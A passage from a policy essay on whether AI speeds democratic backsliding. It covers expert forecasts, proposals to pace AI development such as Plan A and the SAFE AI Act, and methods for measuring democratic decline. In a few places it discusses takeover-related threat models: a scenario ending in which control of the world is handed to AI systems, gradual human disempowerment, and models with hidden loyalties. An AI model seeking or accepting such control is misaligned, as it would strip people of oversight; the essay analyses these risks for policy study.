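| Authoritarian states in the top ten, central estimate for 2040 | – | about 2 | – |
| Chance of four or more | – | – | about 25% |
| Chance of five or more | – | – | 5% |

The first three rows can be compared directly. The probability of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, is five times as high under rapid progress by either date, and cybercrime losses are about 52% higher. The last three rows have no pair to compare, so they can't show how much, if at all, experts think speed affects authoritarianism.

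These invented figures illustrate the problem. The last column fits the published result for rapid progress, and the other two show possible answers to the question without an assumption about speed.

| Authoritarian states in 2040 | No assumption, if speed matters | No assumption, if speed doesn't matter | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 80% | 55% | 55% |
| Three | 12% | 20% | 20% |
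| Four or more | 8% | 25% | 25% |

The central estimate is two in all three columns. The published numbers would be the same whether rapid progress tripled the chance of a bad outcome or left it unchanged.

Experts probably think speed matters. Those who predicted more authoritarian states wrote that rapid progress would strengthen the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought it would widen the range of political outcomes, especially toward less democratic ones. A forecaster who believes this might leave the central estimate at two and raise only the chance of four or more, so the missing figures for slow progress are especially important. The chance of four or more under slow progress would be about 5% if the effect of speed were as large as for catastrophes, and about 16% if it were as small as for cybercrime.

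The institute's summary doesn't explain why some forecasters expected fewer authoritarian states, but it reports a disagreement over the catastrophe question that may also apply to authoritarianism. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether harm would reach the threshold of 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules first. Democracy might be protected in a similar way if an early abuse of AI alarmed voters and judges while they could still act. V-Dem found that democracies often recover from decline, but an abuse that nobody notices would not prompt this response.

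### From a conditional forecast to an overall risk

Like nonplus's estimate, the 25% is conditional, so its contribution to the overall risk is proportional to the chance of rapid progress. Rapid progress would contribute 5 percentage points if it had a 20% chance, and 15 if it had a 60% chance.

LEAP's best-known number on this can't be used in the calculation because it isn't a probability. In the first survey, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and later corrected it. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that a predicted share of votes is different from a probability. For example, a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 40% chance and is sure that everyone would recognise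 it expects either the whole panel or none of it to vote "rapid", and the most likely share is zero. The institute asked again about the timing of rapid progress in LEAP's eighth wave, described in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

Even a complete set of conditional forecasts wouldn't measure the effect of speed alone. In a world where AI progress is rapid by 2030, governments probably subsidised AI heavily and regulated it lightly, and such governments may be less careful about how the police use it. Part of any difference between fast and slow worlds would then come from politics.

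Panellists in Wave 9 weren't asked to assume anything about courts, laws or leaders, so each had to average over many political futures. The 25% could be the average of a 10% risk with strong safeguards and a 40% risk with weak ones, if the two were equally likely. Or safeguards might hardly matter, and the risk could be near 25% either way.

The panel separately forecast one political decision. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models came two days after the survey closed, and it didn't count because the models were already public. A qualifying restriction might still not limit the government's own access.

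### What the threshold misses

Wave 9 used the classification in the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU)'s yearly index, most recently *Democracy Index 2025* (2026). The index scores countries from 0 to 10 and classes those at 4 or below as authoritarian. A country can lose much of its democracy before its score falls that low. For years the EIU classed Orbán's Hungary as a "flawed democracy", its second-highest category, while V-Dem called it an autocracy. The EIU still classed Erdoğan's Turkey as "hybrid", one category above authoritarian, long after the purge of judges there.

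The imagined prime minister who sues journalists and transfers judges might therefore never affect the forecast. The recent decline of the United States does not affect it either, since the count in 2026 is still two. The question is suited to detecting a dramatic failure in a major power, but it measures institutional erosion poorly. A forecaster could expect AI to weaken all eight democracies and still answer "two".

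Restricting the question to the largest economies also excludes most of the places where AI might do the most damage soonest, including most of the autocracies and weak democracies in the trade study by Beraja and colleagues. If the question counts whichever economies are largest in 2040, the total could also change because a country's economy grew or shrank, even if no country changed how it is governed.

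LEAP's panellists are AI experts, and most presumably don't study how democracies fail. The superforecasters are a useful check because they have a record of accuracy on many subjects, and they agreed with the experts on the central estimate. Neither group has a record on questions like this one, which take fourteen years to resolve.

### Surveys that vary policy or ask about institutions

Unlike LEAP, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* varied policy instead of speed. Researchers asked 272 experts how severe 24 kinds of AI risk might become by 2030 under two scenarios. In the first, governments and companies took no new measures specific to AI. In the second, they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts usually see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own.

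The experts expected these efforts to reduce the harm, but the average probability of a catastrophic outcome from the centralisation of power stayed above 10%. One expert called this risk "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it.

The survey's measures were modest, so this result may not count against the political view. They didn't include a legislature that refuses to fund an automated police force, or a court that can make the executive obey. The survey also defined catastrophe broadly enough to include losses of more than $100 billion. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* lists a global collapse of democracy or permanent authoritarian rule as the worst level for democratic norms, and an authoritarian takeover one level below. The 10% therefore isn't an estimate of the chance that a particular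 democracy fails.

The estimates are also surprisingly high. Even with the extra measures, experts on average gave each of the 24 risks, including unequal performance across groups of users, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within about five years. Some experts may have interpreted "catastrophic" loosely. The study reports averages, which a few very high estimates can raise, while LEAP reports medians, which such estimates barely affect. The difference between the two policy cases is probably more informative than either number alone.

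In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that only 5% of the 350 foreign policy experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) expect domestic institutions, such as courts and regulators, to keep up with AI by 2035. This is the share of respondents who hold that view, not a 5% probability that institutions will keep up. Respondents were split over the technology itself, with 46% expecting a few actors to keep control of the most advanced AI and 54% expecting it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Pessimism about institutions therefore seems not to depend on one view of how AI will develop. More than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. That fits CFG's Diplomacy scenario, but waiting for an accident offers little protection against a decline that happens gradually and legally.

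The CFR survey didn't ask how the answers would change if AI advanced more slowly, and the MIT study didn't specify a speed. LEAP specified the speed but not the safeguards. Estimating how speed and safeguards interact would require the same people to forecast the same political outcome under all four combinations of slow or rapid progress and weak or strong safeguards.

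## Whether slowing AI would lower the risk

The forecasters had to take the speed of AI progress as given, but governments may be able to control it. Around the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when companies may develop AI above a given level of capability. Dario Amodei made a similar case that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it.

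Speed is then partly a political choice, though slowing AI can reduce authoritarian harm only to the extent that speed matters.

### What Plan A recommends

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. It describes what its six authors think governments should do, rather than what they predict will happen. They consider the scenario plausible enough to aim for, though one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, accepts that governments will probably not listen. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

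The deal depends on controlling the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments first find almost all of these chips and move them to licensed data centres. Each side sends auditors to the other's data centres to check that the monitoring equipment works, and auditors in the chip factories make sure that new chips also go to licensed data centres. The equipment would take a year or two to develop. The United States could then be confident about at least 98.5% of China's chips. If China hypothetically had ten million, the other 1.5% would be 150,000 chips, so some cheating would remain possible.

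According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, Plan A is meant to prevent both loss of human control and a temporary monopoly over superintelligence by a small group of executives or officials. Under the plan, companies in many countries would catch up until they were near the frontier. According to Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work.

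Even with this slowdown, change would feel very fast. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox note that in the scenario the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. A "Citizen's Dividend" shares out the new wealth. Plan A would therefore do little to reassure people who think the main danger is the replacement of human workers. It delays superintelligence by ten years, but within about that time most Americans lose the power to strike and come to depend on a payment that a future government could try to cut.

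### What a delay could achieve

Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote the plan, told Axios that he wanted the change to take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. The extra time could let legislatures write rules for automated police forces and let courts, which work slowly, settle disputes about them. American voters would also have more say over who is in charge. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, the president will be whoever won in 2028, but a delay until 2040 would let voters choose again in 2032 and 2036.

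A slowdown could also narrow the gaps between AI developers. In the earlier example of two companies, a six-month lead grew to five years of progress. If a deal limited AI to doubling the pace of research, and openness cut the lead to one month, the gap would peak at two months of progress. The leader would have a much smaller advantage to exploit.

Slowing AI would help a country only if the country used the extra time well. If the current wave of democratic decline continued, a delay would mean that superintelligence arrived when courts and legislatures were weaker. But many declines reverse, and a country in decline in 2030 could recover by 2040. Delay therefore makes the outcome depend less on who holds office in a particular year and more on whether the country's institutions can correct a bad choice. That helps a country with competitive elections, but in an established autocracy, ten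 more years may only give the police time to install better systems.

### The power to enforce a slowdown

Limits on AI need an enforcer, and a body that could halt AI development everywhere would have extraordinary power. Some critics think this danger outweighs the one a slowdown is supposed to remove. Chip controls differ from the uranium controls that supporters often compare them to. A government can track uranium without monitoring anyone who uses the electricity it produces, but AI chips serve a huge variety of purposes, and the critics know of no technical way to identify only the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy. They think building a monitoring system is especially reckless while many democracies are in decline, because a leader could take it over and keep it permanently.

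Plan A concentrates on large data centres and would not require inspecting people's laptops, which limits how intrusive it is. But it would ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. People would have to use a company's servers instead, and the plan exempts only part of that use from data retention. A government that took control of the retained records could learn what its critics had asked the models.

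The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes the plan's transparency but objects that the deal has no decision procedures. This gap is serious because somebody will have to decide which data centres get a licence and when AI may advance further. If the deal doesn't set the procedures for this, the most powerful people involved probably will.

One of Plan A's authors, replying in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, accepted that the United States and China could start with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version. The author argued that the other proposals have the same weakness, and that Plan A at least gives more companies in more countries access to frontier AI and lets the public see more of what they do. The author also said the plan would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with much less data retention.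 Both changes would make the plan safer for a government's critics.

Access for more countries doesn't stop a government from using AI against its own citizens, however. Chinese auditors in Texas would look for secret AI training, and would have no reason to object if the American government used its licensed data centres to track journalists. The same goes for American auditors in China. Because the deal protects governments only from each other, citizens would still need their own courts and legislatures to protect them.

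Suppose a country has a 30% chance of ending up with weak safeguards. Using the invented risks in the table at the start, its risk of losing free elections is 17.6% with fast AI (0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 40%) and 8.8% with slow AI, if the chance of weak safeguards stays the same. The power to enforce a slowdown would have to raise that chance from 30% to 85% to cancel the benefit.

The slowdown looks worthwhile on the assumption that fast AI doubles the risk. If fast AI raised the risk by only a quarter, a slowdown would stop being worthwhile once the chance of weak safeguards passed 44%. So people who disagree about whether to build a powerful regulator may agree about how dangerous it would be, and disagree only about how much the speed of AI affects the risk.

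Even stricter proposals would leave some risk of authoritarian harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous advances while leaving current AI available. The coalition would track chips, restrict dangerous research and limit the computation used to train a model. Supporters of this approach concede that it opens some routes to authoritarian rule, though they expect fewer than if the AI race continues. A halt also wouldn't prevent harm from what today's AI can already do, such as analyze location data bought from brokers.

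Some people want to go further and make it a crime to spread new AI research. In a discussion of the plan, an author from the AI Futures Project said that limiting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew a very efficient way to build superintelligence, each could use it without telling the other. Slowing AI through secrecy could thus create the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

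### Objections from one of the project's consultants

The AI Futures Project asked one of its paid consultants to publish a critique alongside Plan A. The consultant describes the scenario as an optimistic forecast that makes it hard to tell what the project wants from what it merely considers realistic. The most important example is the ending, in which people start to trust AI systems in 2039 and hand over control of the world to them in 2040. The consultant thinks this is far too abrupt for ordinary people to understand and agree to, and objects that international regulators would run the process, whereas each country's citizens should decide how much influence AI has over them. The ending is a planned version of the outcome feared by people who worry about gradual disempowerment.

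The consultant also thinks that Plan A pays too much attention to rivalry between the United States and China. Both governments may become cautious anyway as AI disrupts politics at home. An international deal would be sturdier if it grew out of domestic regulation, whereas leaders who negotiated one from the top down could easily use it to consolidate power. Finally, the consultant thinks the plan accepts the idea of a sudden jump in capability too readily, since AI has so far changed the world much less than people would have expected from its test scores. The consultant expects the AI industry to gain power gradually over 10 to 20 years.

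In reply, one of the plan's authors expressed some sympathy with the criticisms but firmly rejected the last one, citing a series of mostly accurate forecasts going back to 2021 and AI companies' revenue, which had grown faster than *AI 2027* forecast. The author also argued that AI is already speeding up AI research, and that this may be its most important effect. This is a fair answer about AI companies, but it doesn't show that governments and armies will change as quickly.

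The project has since moved closer to its critic's position on domestic regulation. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that it might be good to start with American rules and extend them to other countries later, though they called their proposals tentative. The project was less receptive to Séb Krier, who worked with Bullock and Hammond on the study of states and free societies. He complained that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accuses him of misrepresenting the plan.

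### If only some countries slow down, or the deal fails

A slowdown in democracies alone could help an autocracy take the lead. Lifland and colleagues answer that American limits would slow China too. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and may steal American methods, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy. This is plausible while China is behind, but once Chinese companies caught up, they would have nothing left to copy and American limits would no longer hold them back. Limits in democracies alone are therefore safest when they are short, or when governments use the time to bring China into an agreement.

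An agreement that collapsed could be worse than none. Plan A lets the world keep adding chips but holds back better algorithms, so anyone who abandoned the deal could quickly apply better algorithms to an enormous stock of chips. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that an intelligence explosion would run 25 times as fast if the deal failed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it failed in 2040. A year-long explosion would then take about two weeks after a failure in 2033 and perhaps a day after one in 2040.

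A shorter intelligence explosion would undo much of the benefit of keeping companies close together. If the explosion lasts a year, a company one month behind its rival misses a twelfth of it. If it lasts two weeks, the rival finishes before that company starts. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion prefers to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years and would leave fewer chips for anyone to seize. But algorithms are much harder to monitor than data centres.

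### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, an American proposal from late 2026, shows what a legal power to slow AI might look like. House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and House Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe what they call the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even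 internally. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

These powers would belong to officials who answer to the president. An administration that wanted to punish a company for criticising it, as the California court found in Anthropic's case, could threaten to halt that company's best model. It could also set generous limits for a company that helped it. The evaluators might find a hidden loyalty that a company's staff had missed, but they would also give the executive an early look at the most capable systems in the country.

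Leaving the law as it is wouldn't remove this danger. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, it used export controls, which weren't designed for frontier AI. LawAI criticises the lack of due process for the company and argues that Congress should pass legislation to fix the problem. A statute can at least set out when officials may act and how a company can challenge them.

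The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process and describes the emergency power as targeted and for serious and immediate dangers. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and states could pass stronger protections. State laws would be a limited check on federal power, because a state could add restrictions but couldn't release a model that the federal government had halted.

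Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a much tighter check. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington would decide whether to stop a model, and could do so only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. These limits would make political abuse harder, but the bill comes from a company it would regulate. The threshold would also probably not cover a model that helped a president purge disloyal officials, since a purge need not injure anyone.

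Some defenders of democracy want the government to have more power over AI companies. Common Cause, which campaigns for fair elections, signed a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that asked the Senate to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding safety standards. The signatories didn't consider company promises an adequate check. They also asked Congress to preserve states' right to go further.

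Limiting the growth of AI capabilities requires a way to measure it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviewed an earlier federal proposal, found no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Under that proposal, CAISI would have had to develop the methods later with the companies it was measuring. The institute pointed to a precedent in cybersecurity, where officials still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years after Congress passed a law on reporting them. Vague measures would give regulators a lot of discretion, which they could use sensibly or abuse for partisan ends.

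As of early December 2026, the SAFE AI Act is only a draft with one Republican backer. Its sponsors would need to introduce it in the new Congress that meets in January, and President Trump could veto it. Under the bill, the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues think this delay is far too long given how fast AI is advancing. If the bill became law in July 2027, the current administration would have the emergency power for the rest of its term, but most of the other provisions would not start until around January 2029, when a new president takes office.

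A bill that California legislators introduced on 8 December would leave less to officials' judgment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers could use for frontier AI research. After changing a model, a developer would also have to wait a set period before using it to automate that research. The developer could sell the model to customers in the meantime, so it would have less reason to keep its best systems to itself. The bill would not regulate how the police or the army use the AI systems they buy.

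### Slowing AI, limiting its use and widening access

People often discuss these three policies as if they were one, although a country could adopt any of them without the others.

| Policy | Who recommends it | What it leaves alone | When it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow development | Mainly people who think speed drives the risk | Repression with existing AI | Autocracies don't take part, nobody restrains the enforcer, or the deal collapses |
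| Restrict government uses | Mainly people who stress political choices; the replacement view adds limits on automating key posts | Company leaders with powerful private systems | Weak rules make an abusive system look legitimate |
| Widen access | Forethought, as a check on exclusive access | Who commands the police and army | Criminals cause enough harm for voters to accept emergency powers |

The three positions overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest. Most of Forethought's recommendations concern how governments use AI and who else has access to it, while Kapoor and colleagues see some value in slowing down. For people worried about replacement, slowing AI research is useful only if it also slows the loss of human jobs or gives a country time to decide which posts humans must hold. Plan A does little to slow job losses. It could give a country time to decide, but only if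 legislatures acted early, while workers still had some leverage.

The policies can also work against one another. The Centre for Future Generations argues that open-weight models prevent power from concentrating but need strong defences against misuse. Banning them might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it would also take a private tool away from journalists and opposition parties. The June order on Anthropic's models restricted access without limiting AI research.

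A slowdown would be especially dangerous if it applied only to the AI that companies sell to the public. Armies and security agencies could keep developing AI in secret, and each year of delay would widen their advantage over those meant to restrain them. Limits on development therefore need to cover the government's own projects, with inspectors who report to the legislature and courts as well as to the president. Congress could combine these limits with rules on how agencies use AI. A bipartisan House draft from June already linked the two subjects, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and called for oversight of government adoption of AI.

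## What evidence would allow forecasts of gradual institutional decline

With today's data, nobody could tell whether limiting police use of AI had strengthened a country's courts and press a few years later. A coup is obvious within days, but political scientists can disagree for years about whether a democracy has declined at all. A reliable forecast of gradual decline would need a sound measure of decline, forecasters with a record of accuracy, data on which countries are exposed to AI, and a way to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the governments that buy it.

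### Whether the experts have become gloomier

Nord and colleagues' count of 44 declining countries rests largely on expert judgments about things like press freedom. In 2023 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng suggested that the experts' standards might have changed more than the countries had. News about democratic decline has become more common, and an expert who reads a lot of it may rate a country lower for things that experts would have overlooked in 2000.

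Little and Meng looked at facts that leave less room for judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They accepted that some countries, including Hungary and Venezuela, had declined, but doubted the worldwide trend.

The same bias could distort research on AI. Experts who expect AI to damage democracy might give lower scores to countries they know have bought it, and the data would then show a harmful effect that existed only in the ratings.

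V-Dem's researchers disagree with Little and Meng. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues argue that if experts had become more pessimistic in general, most countries' scores would have fallen together. But between 2012 and 2022, electoral democracy clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11, and showed no clear change in more than 100. V-Dem also lets experts revise their old scores, so experts who had become stricter could have lowered them. Fewer than 1.4% changed any score in 2019 or later, and their changes did not lean towards pessimism.

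The revision test is the weaker of the two, because an expert who has become stricter may not revise old scores. V-Dem's statistical model can correct for one harsh expert among several, but Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge that it probably couldn't correct for all of a country's experts becoming harsher at once.

Their criticism of the alternative, Little and Meng's index, is stronger. The index weights its 12 indicators equally, so having no term limits counts as much as having no voting rights at all. For 43% of the yearly country scores, at least a quarter of the indicators are missing. Even accurate data can mislead. Turkey, for example, adopted term limits while Erdoğan was centralising power.

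Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested the bias more directly in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, an experiment on 334 of V-Dem's experts. They asked half of the experts about democracy worldwide before asking about the trend in their own country, and reversed the order for the rest. On a scale from 0 for a large decline to 1 for a large improvement, experts asked about the world first rated their own country at 0.31 on average. The others gave 0.35, a difference that could easily be chance. The survey also asked about the quality of local restaurants. Asking about global democracy first lowered the average restaurant rating from 0.71 to 0.63, which probably wasn't chance.

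The experiment can't rule out a bias in the democracy ratings, though the experts may have been more careful about democracy than about restaurants. Its margin of error allows for a drop of up to 0.11 in the democracy ratings, which is larger than the drop for restaurants. Changing the question order is also a much weaker influence than years of alarming news, and 88% of the experts already thought global democracy had declined.

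### Predicting scores from observable facts

Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues held the experts' standards fixed in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*. They collected 26 observable facts about each country, such as vote shares and changes of government, and trained a model to predict expert-based scores from them, using only years before 2000. They then applied the model to later years. Its predictions show roughly how experts with the old standards would have scored those years. The table gives world averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

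| Index | Published scores | Predictions from observable facts |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, electoral democracy | Fell from 0.531 in 2012 to 0.494 in 2022 | Fell from 0.553 in 2017 to 0.542 in 2022 |
| Freedom House | Fell from 0.586 in 2005 to 0.526 in 2022 | Rose from 0.607 in 2005 to 0.641 in 2022 |

V-Dem's scores hold up fairly well, since the predictions also fall, though later and by less than a third as much. Freedom House's scores hold up badly, perhaps because the organization reworded some questions and hired many more analysts around 2006.

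Most of the method's 26 facts concern elections, which is a weakness especially when measuring the effects of AI. The model's scores for Hungary, India and Turkey were much more favorable than those of V-Dem's experts. Either the experts were too harsh or the facts missed what those governments did between elections. Knutsen and colleagues report that election indicators fall least often, while indicators of censorship and repression of civic groups are among those that fall most. AI is likely to help governments most with censorship and repression, so an index based on election results could stay level for years while AI helped a government silence its critics.

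AI models could rate countries themselves, which would be cheap and fast. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) found that models largely agreed with V-Dem's experts on many countries. Where they disagreed with the experts, some models were consistently too pessimistic and others too generous. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested newer models on 53 V-Dem indicators for 2023, and every model did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year. This is a serious flaw in a tool for detecting decline, and overall accuracy can hide it. If 95% of scores stay the same each year, a model that copied last year's scores would be 95% accurate and miss every change.

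A sound measure would probably combine several sources. Democratic Erosion's (2025) measurement guide recommends expert scores and objective data for comparing countries, and records of events for showing how erosion happens. A forecast could count a decline only if a country's expert score fell by more than 0.1 and a record of events listed specific acts that explained the fall. Experts could also rate the same fictional countries every year to reveal any change in their standards. Agreement between separate measures is also reassuring, and *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (Wike, 2026) describes such agreement about the United States in 2025.

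### How well statistical models predict decline

V-Dem's PART model estimates each country's risk of moving to a less democratic category within two years. The categories are liberal democracy, electoral democracy, electoral autocracy and closed autocracy. *Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) introduced the model when no public system made such forecasts. The model averages the results of three machine-learning methods, which draw on more than 400 variables covering politics, GDP, coups and armed conflict.

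Countries drop a category in only about 4% of two-year periods, so someone who always predicted stability would be right 96% of the time but would never identify a country about to drop. V-Dem's *V-Forecast* therefore reports two other measures, from tests covering 2010 to 2019 in which the model was trained only on earlier data. Given one country that dropped a category and one that didn't, the model gave the first a higher risk about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Roughly 45% of the countries it flagged as "high risk" went on to drop, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs, compared with 4% of countries picked at random.

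This is a good record for rare events, but PART wasn't built to detect slow decline. The imagined prime minister might spend years weakening the press and the courts before the country dropped a category. A related tool, the Democratic Space Barometer, predicts large changes in six areas of public life, including elections, civic groups and information. But it counts only changes that pass a threshold within one year, so it might never detect decline in a country that got slightly worse every year.

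The latest forecasts from PART and the Barometer (Beger, Maxwell and Morgan, *2022-2023 Forecasts*) cover 2022 and 2023, so neither tool has a record from the years in which governments could buy capable language models. V-Dem also warns that PART is too complex to show which variables drive its predictions. A pattern that held for fifty years may break if AI changes how leaders gain power, and forecasters would get no warning of that from a model that doesn't show what the pattern depends on. More frequent forecasts would help only a little. *Forecasting Regime Breakdown* (Djuve) produces monthly forecasts, but of regime breakdown, a much more dramatic event than gradual decline.

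### Experts as forecasters

The United States has unusually frequent data because the academic watchdog Bright Line Watch regularly asks hundreds of political scientists to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (Bright Line Watch, 2026) reports the average ratings.

| Survey | Average expert rating |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 67 |
| February 2025 | 55 |
| April 2025 | 53 |
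| September 2025 | 54 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 58 |
| February–March 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 60 |

By July 2026 the rating had recovered half of its loss. It was level with the experts' recent rating of Mexico, and Canada's rating was 88.

Political scientists are much less reliable when they predict specific events. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little worked with Bright Line Watch to check 69 earlier predictions of events that would harm democracy. The experts had given these events a 45% chance on average, but only 22% happened. Little, who also questioned the global scores, notes that the most pessimistic forecasters tended to rate American democracy lowest. Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic and most accurate, which offers some support for V-Dem's reliance on country experts.

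Combining the forecasts makes them much more accurate. Mean squared error, a common measure of accuracy, averages the squared gap between each forecast and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Individual experts averaged 0.20, only a little better than always saying 50%. Taking the median expert forecast for each event and correcting it for past pessimism cut the error to 0.10. Little and Bright Line Watch seem to have tested the correction on the same events they used to calculate it, so it may work less well on new ones.

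### Whether markets misprice slow decline

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, are an alternative to expert opinion. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026), an online essay from March, argues that they can't forecast such decline accurately. It tracked nine questions about American democracy on three forecasting sites from October 2025 to March 2026. The median question moved by only 3 percentage points, while expert ratings, according to the essay, fell by 14 points over the same length of time.

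The essay's main explanation is that correcting a wrong price can tie up a trader's money for years. It cites research on 1,787 markets which found that prices were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points when the event was more than 100 days away. Another explanation is that some questions are confusing. For example, one question about an American civil war requires at least 500 combat deaths, and counts only those that occur after the president has invoked the Insurrection Act.

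The comparison with experts fails because the dates don't match. The 14-point fall happened between November 2024 and April 2025, months before the essay's first market prices. During the period the essay studied, the expert rating rose from 54 to 57, so fairly steady markets were about what one would expect. One of the October prices also looks wrong. The essay gives 26% for a question about the end of American democracy "as we know it", but the earlier post it follows up, *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025), recorded 48% on the same day. With the earlier post's October figures, the median change is 5 points.

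Readers of the essay also objected that a rating of democracy today and the probability of a future event are different quantities, so a change in one can't show that the other should have changed. They added that the argument about tied-up money doesn't apply to Metaculus, where forecasters don't bet, and applies only weakly to Manifold, which uses play money.

Prediction markets that use real money are more likely to exaggerate a small risk of democratic collapse than to miss a large one. Suppose a contract pays $1 if democracy collapses within four years, and it costs 5 cents although the true chance is 1%. A trader who bets against collapse risks 95 cents to gain 5, a return of about 1.3% a year if democracy survives. A savings account may pay more, so nobody corrects the price. If the contract cost 10 cents and the true chance were 20%, a trader who bought it could expect to double the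 money in four years, or about 19% a year, and would have a much stronger reason to trade.

The essay is right that vague questions are a problem, and specific ones help. In December 2025 Bright Line Watch launched the Democracy Threat Index on Metaculus, with 39 questions about events that would harm American democracy in 2025–2026 and again in 2027–2028. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events it was then tracking for 2025–2026 had happened.

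But human forecasters can miss even a specific event that has already happened. They gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign soon after leaving active duty, although a former vice admiral had done so in January. They gave a 13% chance that the government would reward a political donor with a large contract, which had also already happened. AI forecasting systems identified both cases but made other mistakes. One gave a 98% chance to an event for which Bright Line Watch found insufficient evidence.

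*The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* also raises the problem that people write questions about the abuses they already know. Bright Line Watch wrote its list in 2025 and then checked how many of the events happened in earlier years. A low count for 2021 may show only that the abuses that year were different from those on the list. Any list of AI abuses written in 2026 would have the same weakness by 2030, so researchers would need to add questions by a rule that didn't depend on who was in power.

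### Which countries are exposed

A pilot index from 2026 is an attempt to measure how vulnerable 27 countries are to backsliding that AI makes worse. It scores each country on five areas: economic inequality, the information environment, divisions among elites, the state's ability to regulate AI, and polarisation. Higher scores mean less vulnerability, and they range from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark.

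New Zealand ranks 10th when the index uses an ordinary average of the five areas, but 19th when it uses a geometric average, which is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together. Suppose one country scores 90 in four areas and 30 in the fifth, while another scores 75 in all five. The uneven country scores higher on the ordinary average, 78 to 75, but lower on the geometric average, 72 to 75, because a single weak area, such as polarisation in New Zealand's case, lowers a geometric average more.

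Neither formula is inherently correct. An ordinary average allows honest courts to make up for a deeply divided public, while a geometric average mostly does not. Past cases of backsliding could help show which is closer to the truth, but the pilot has not yet been tested against them.

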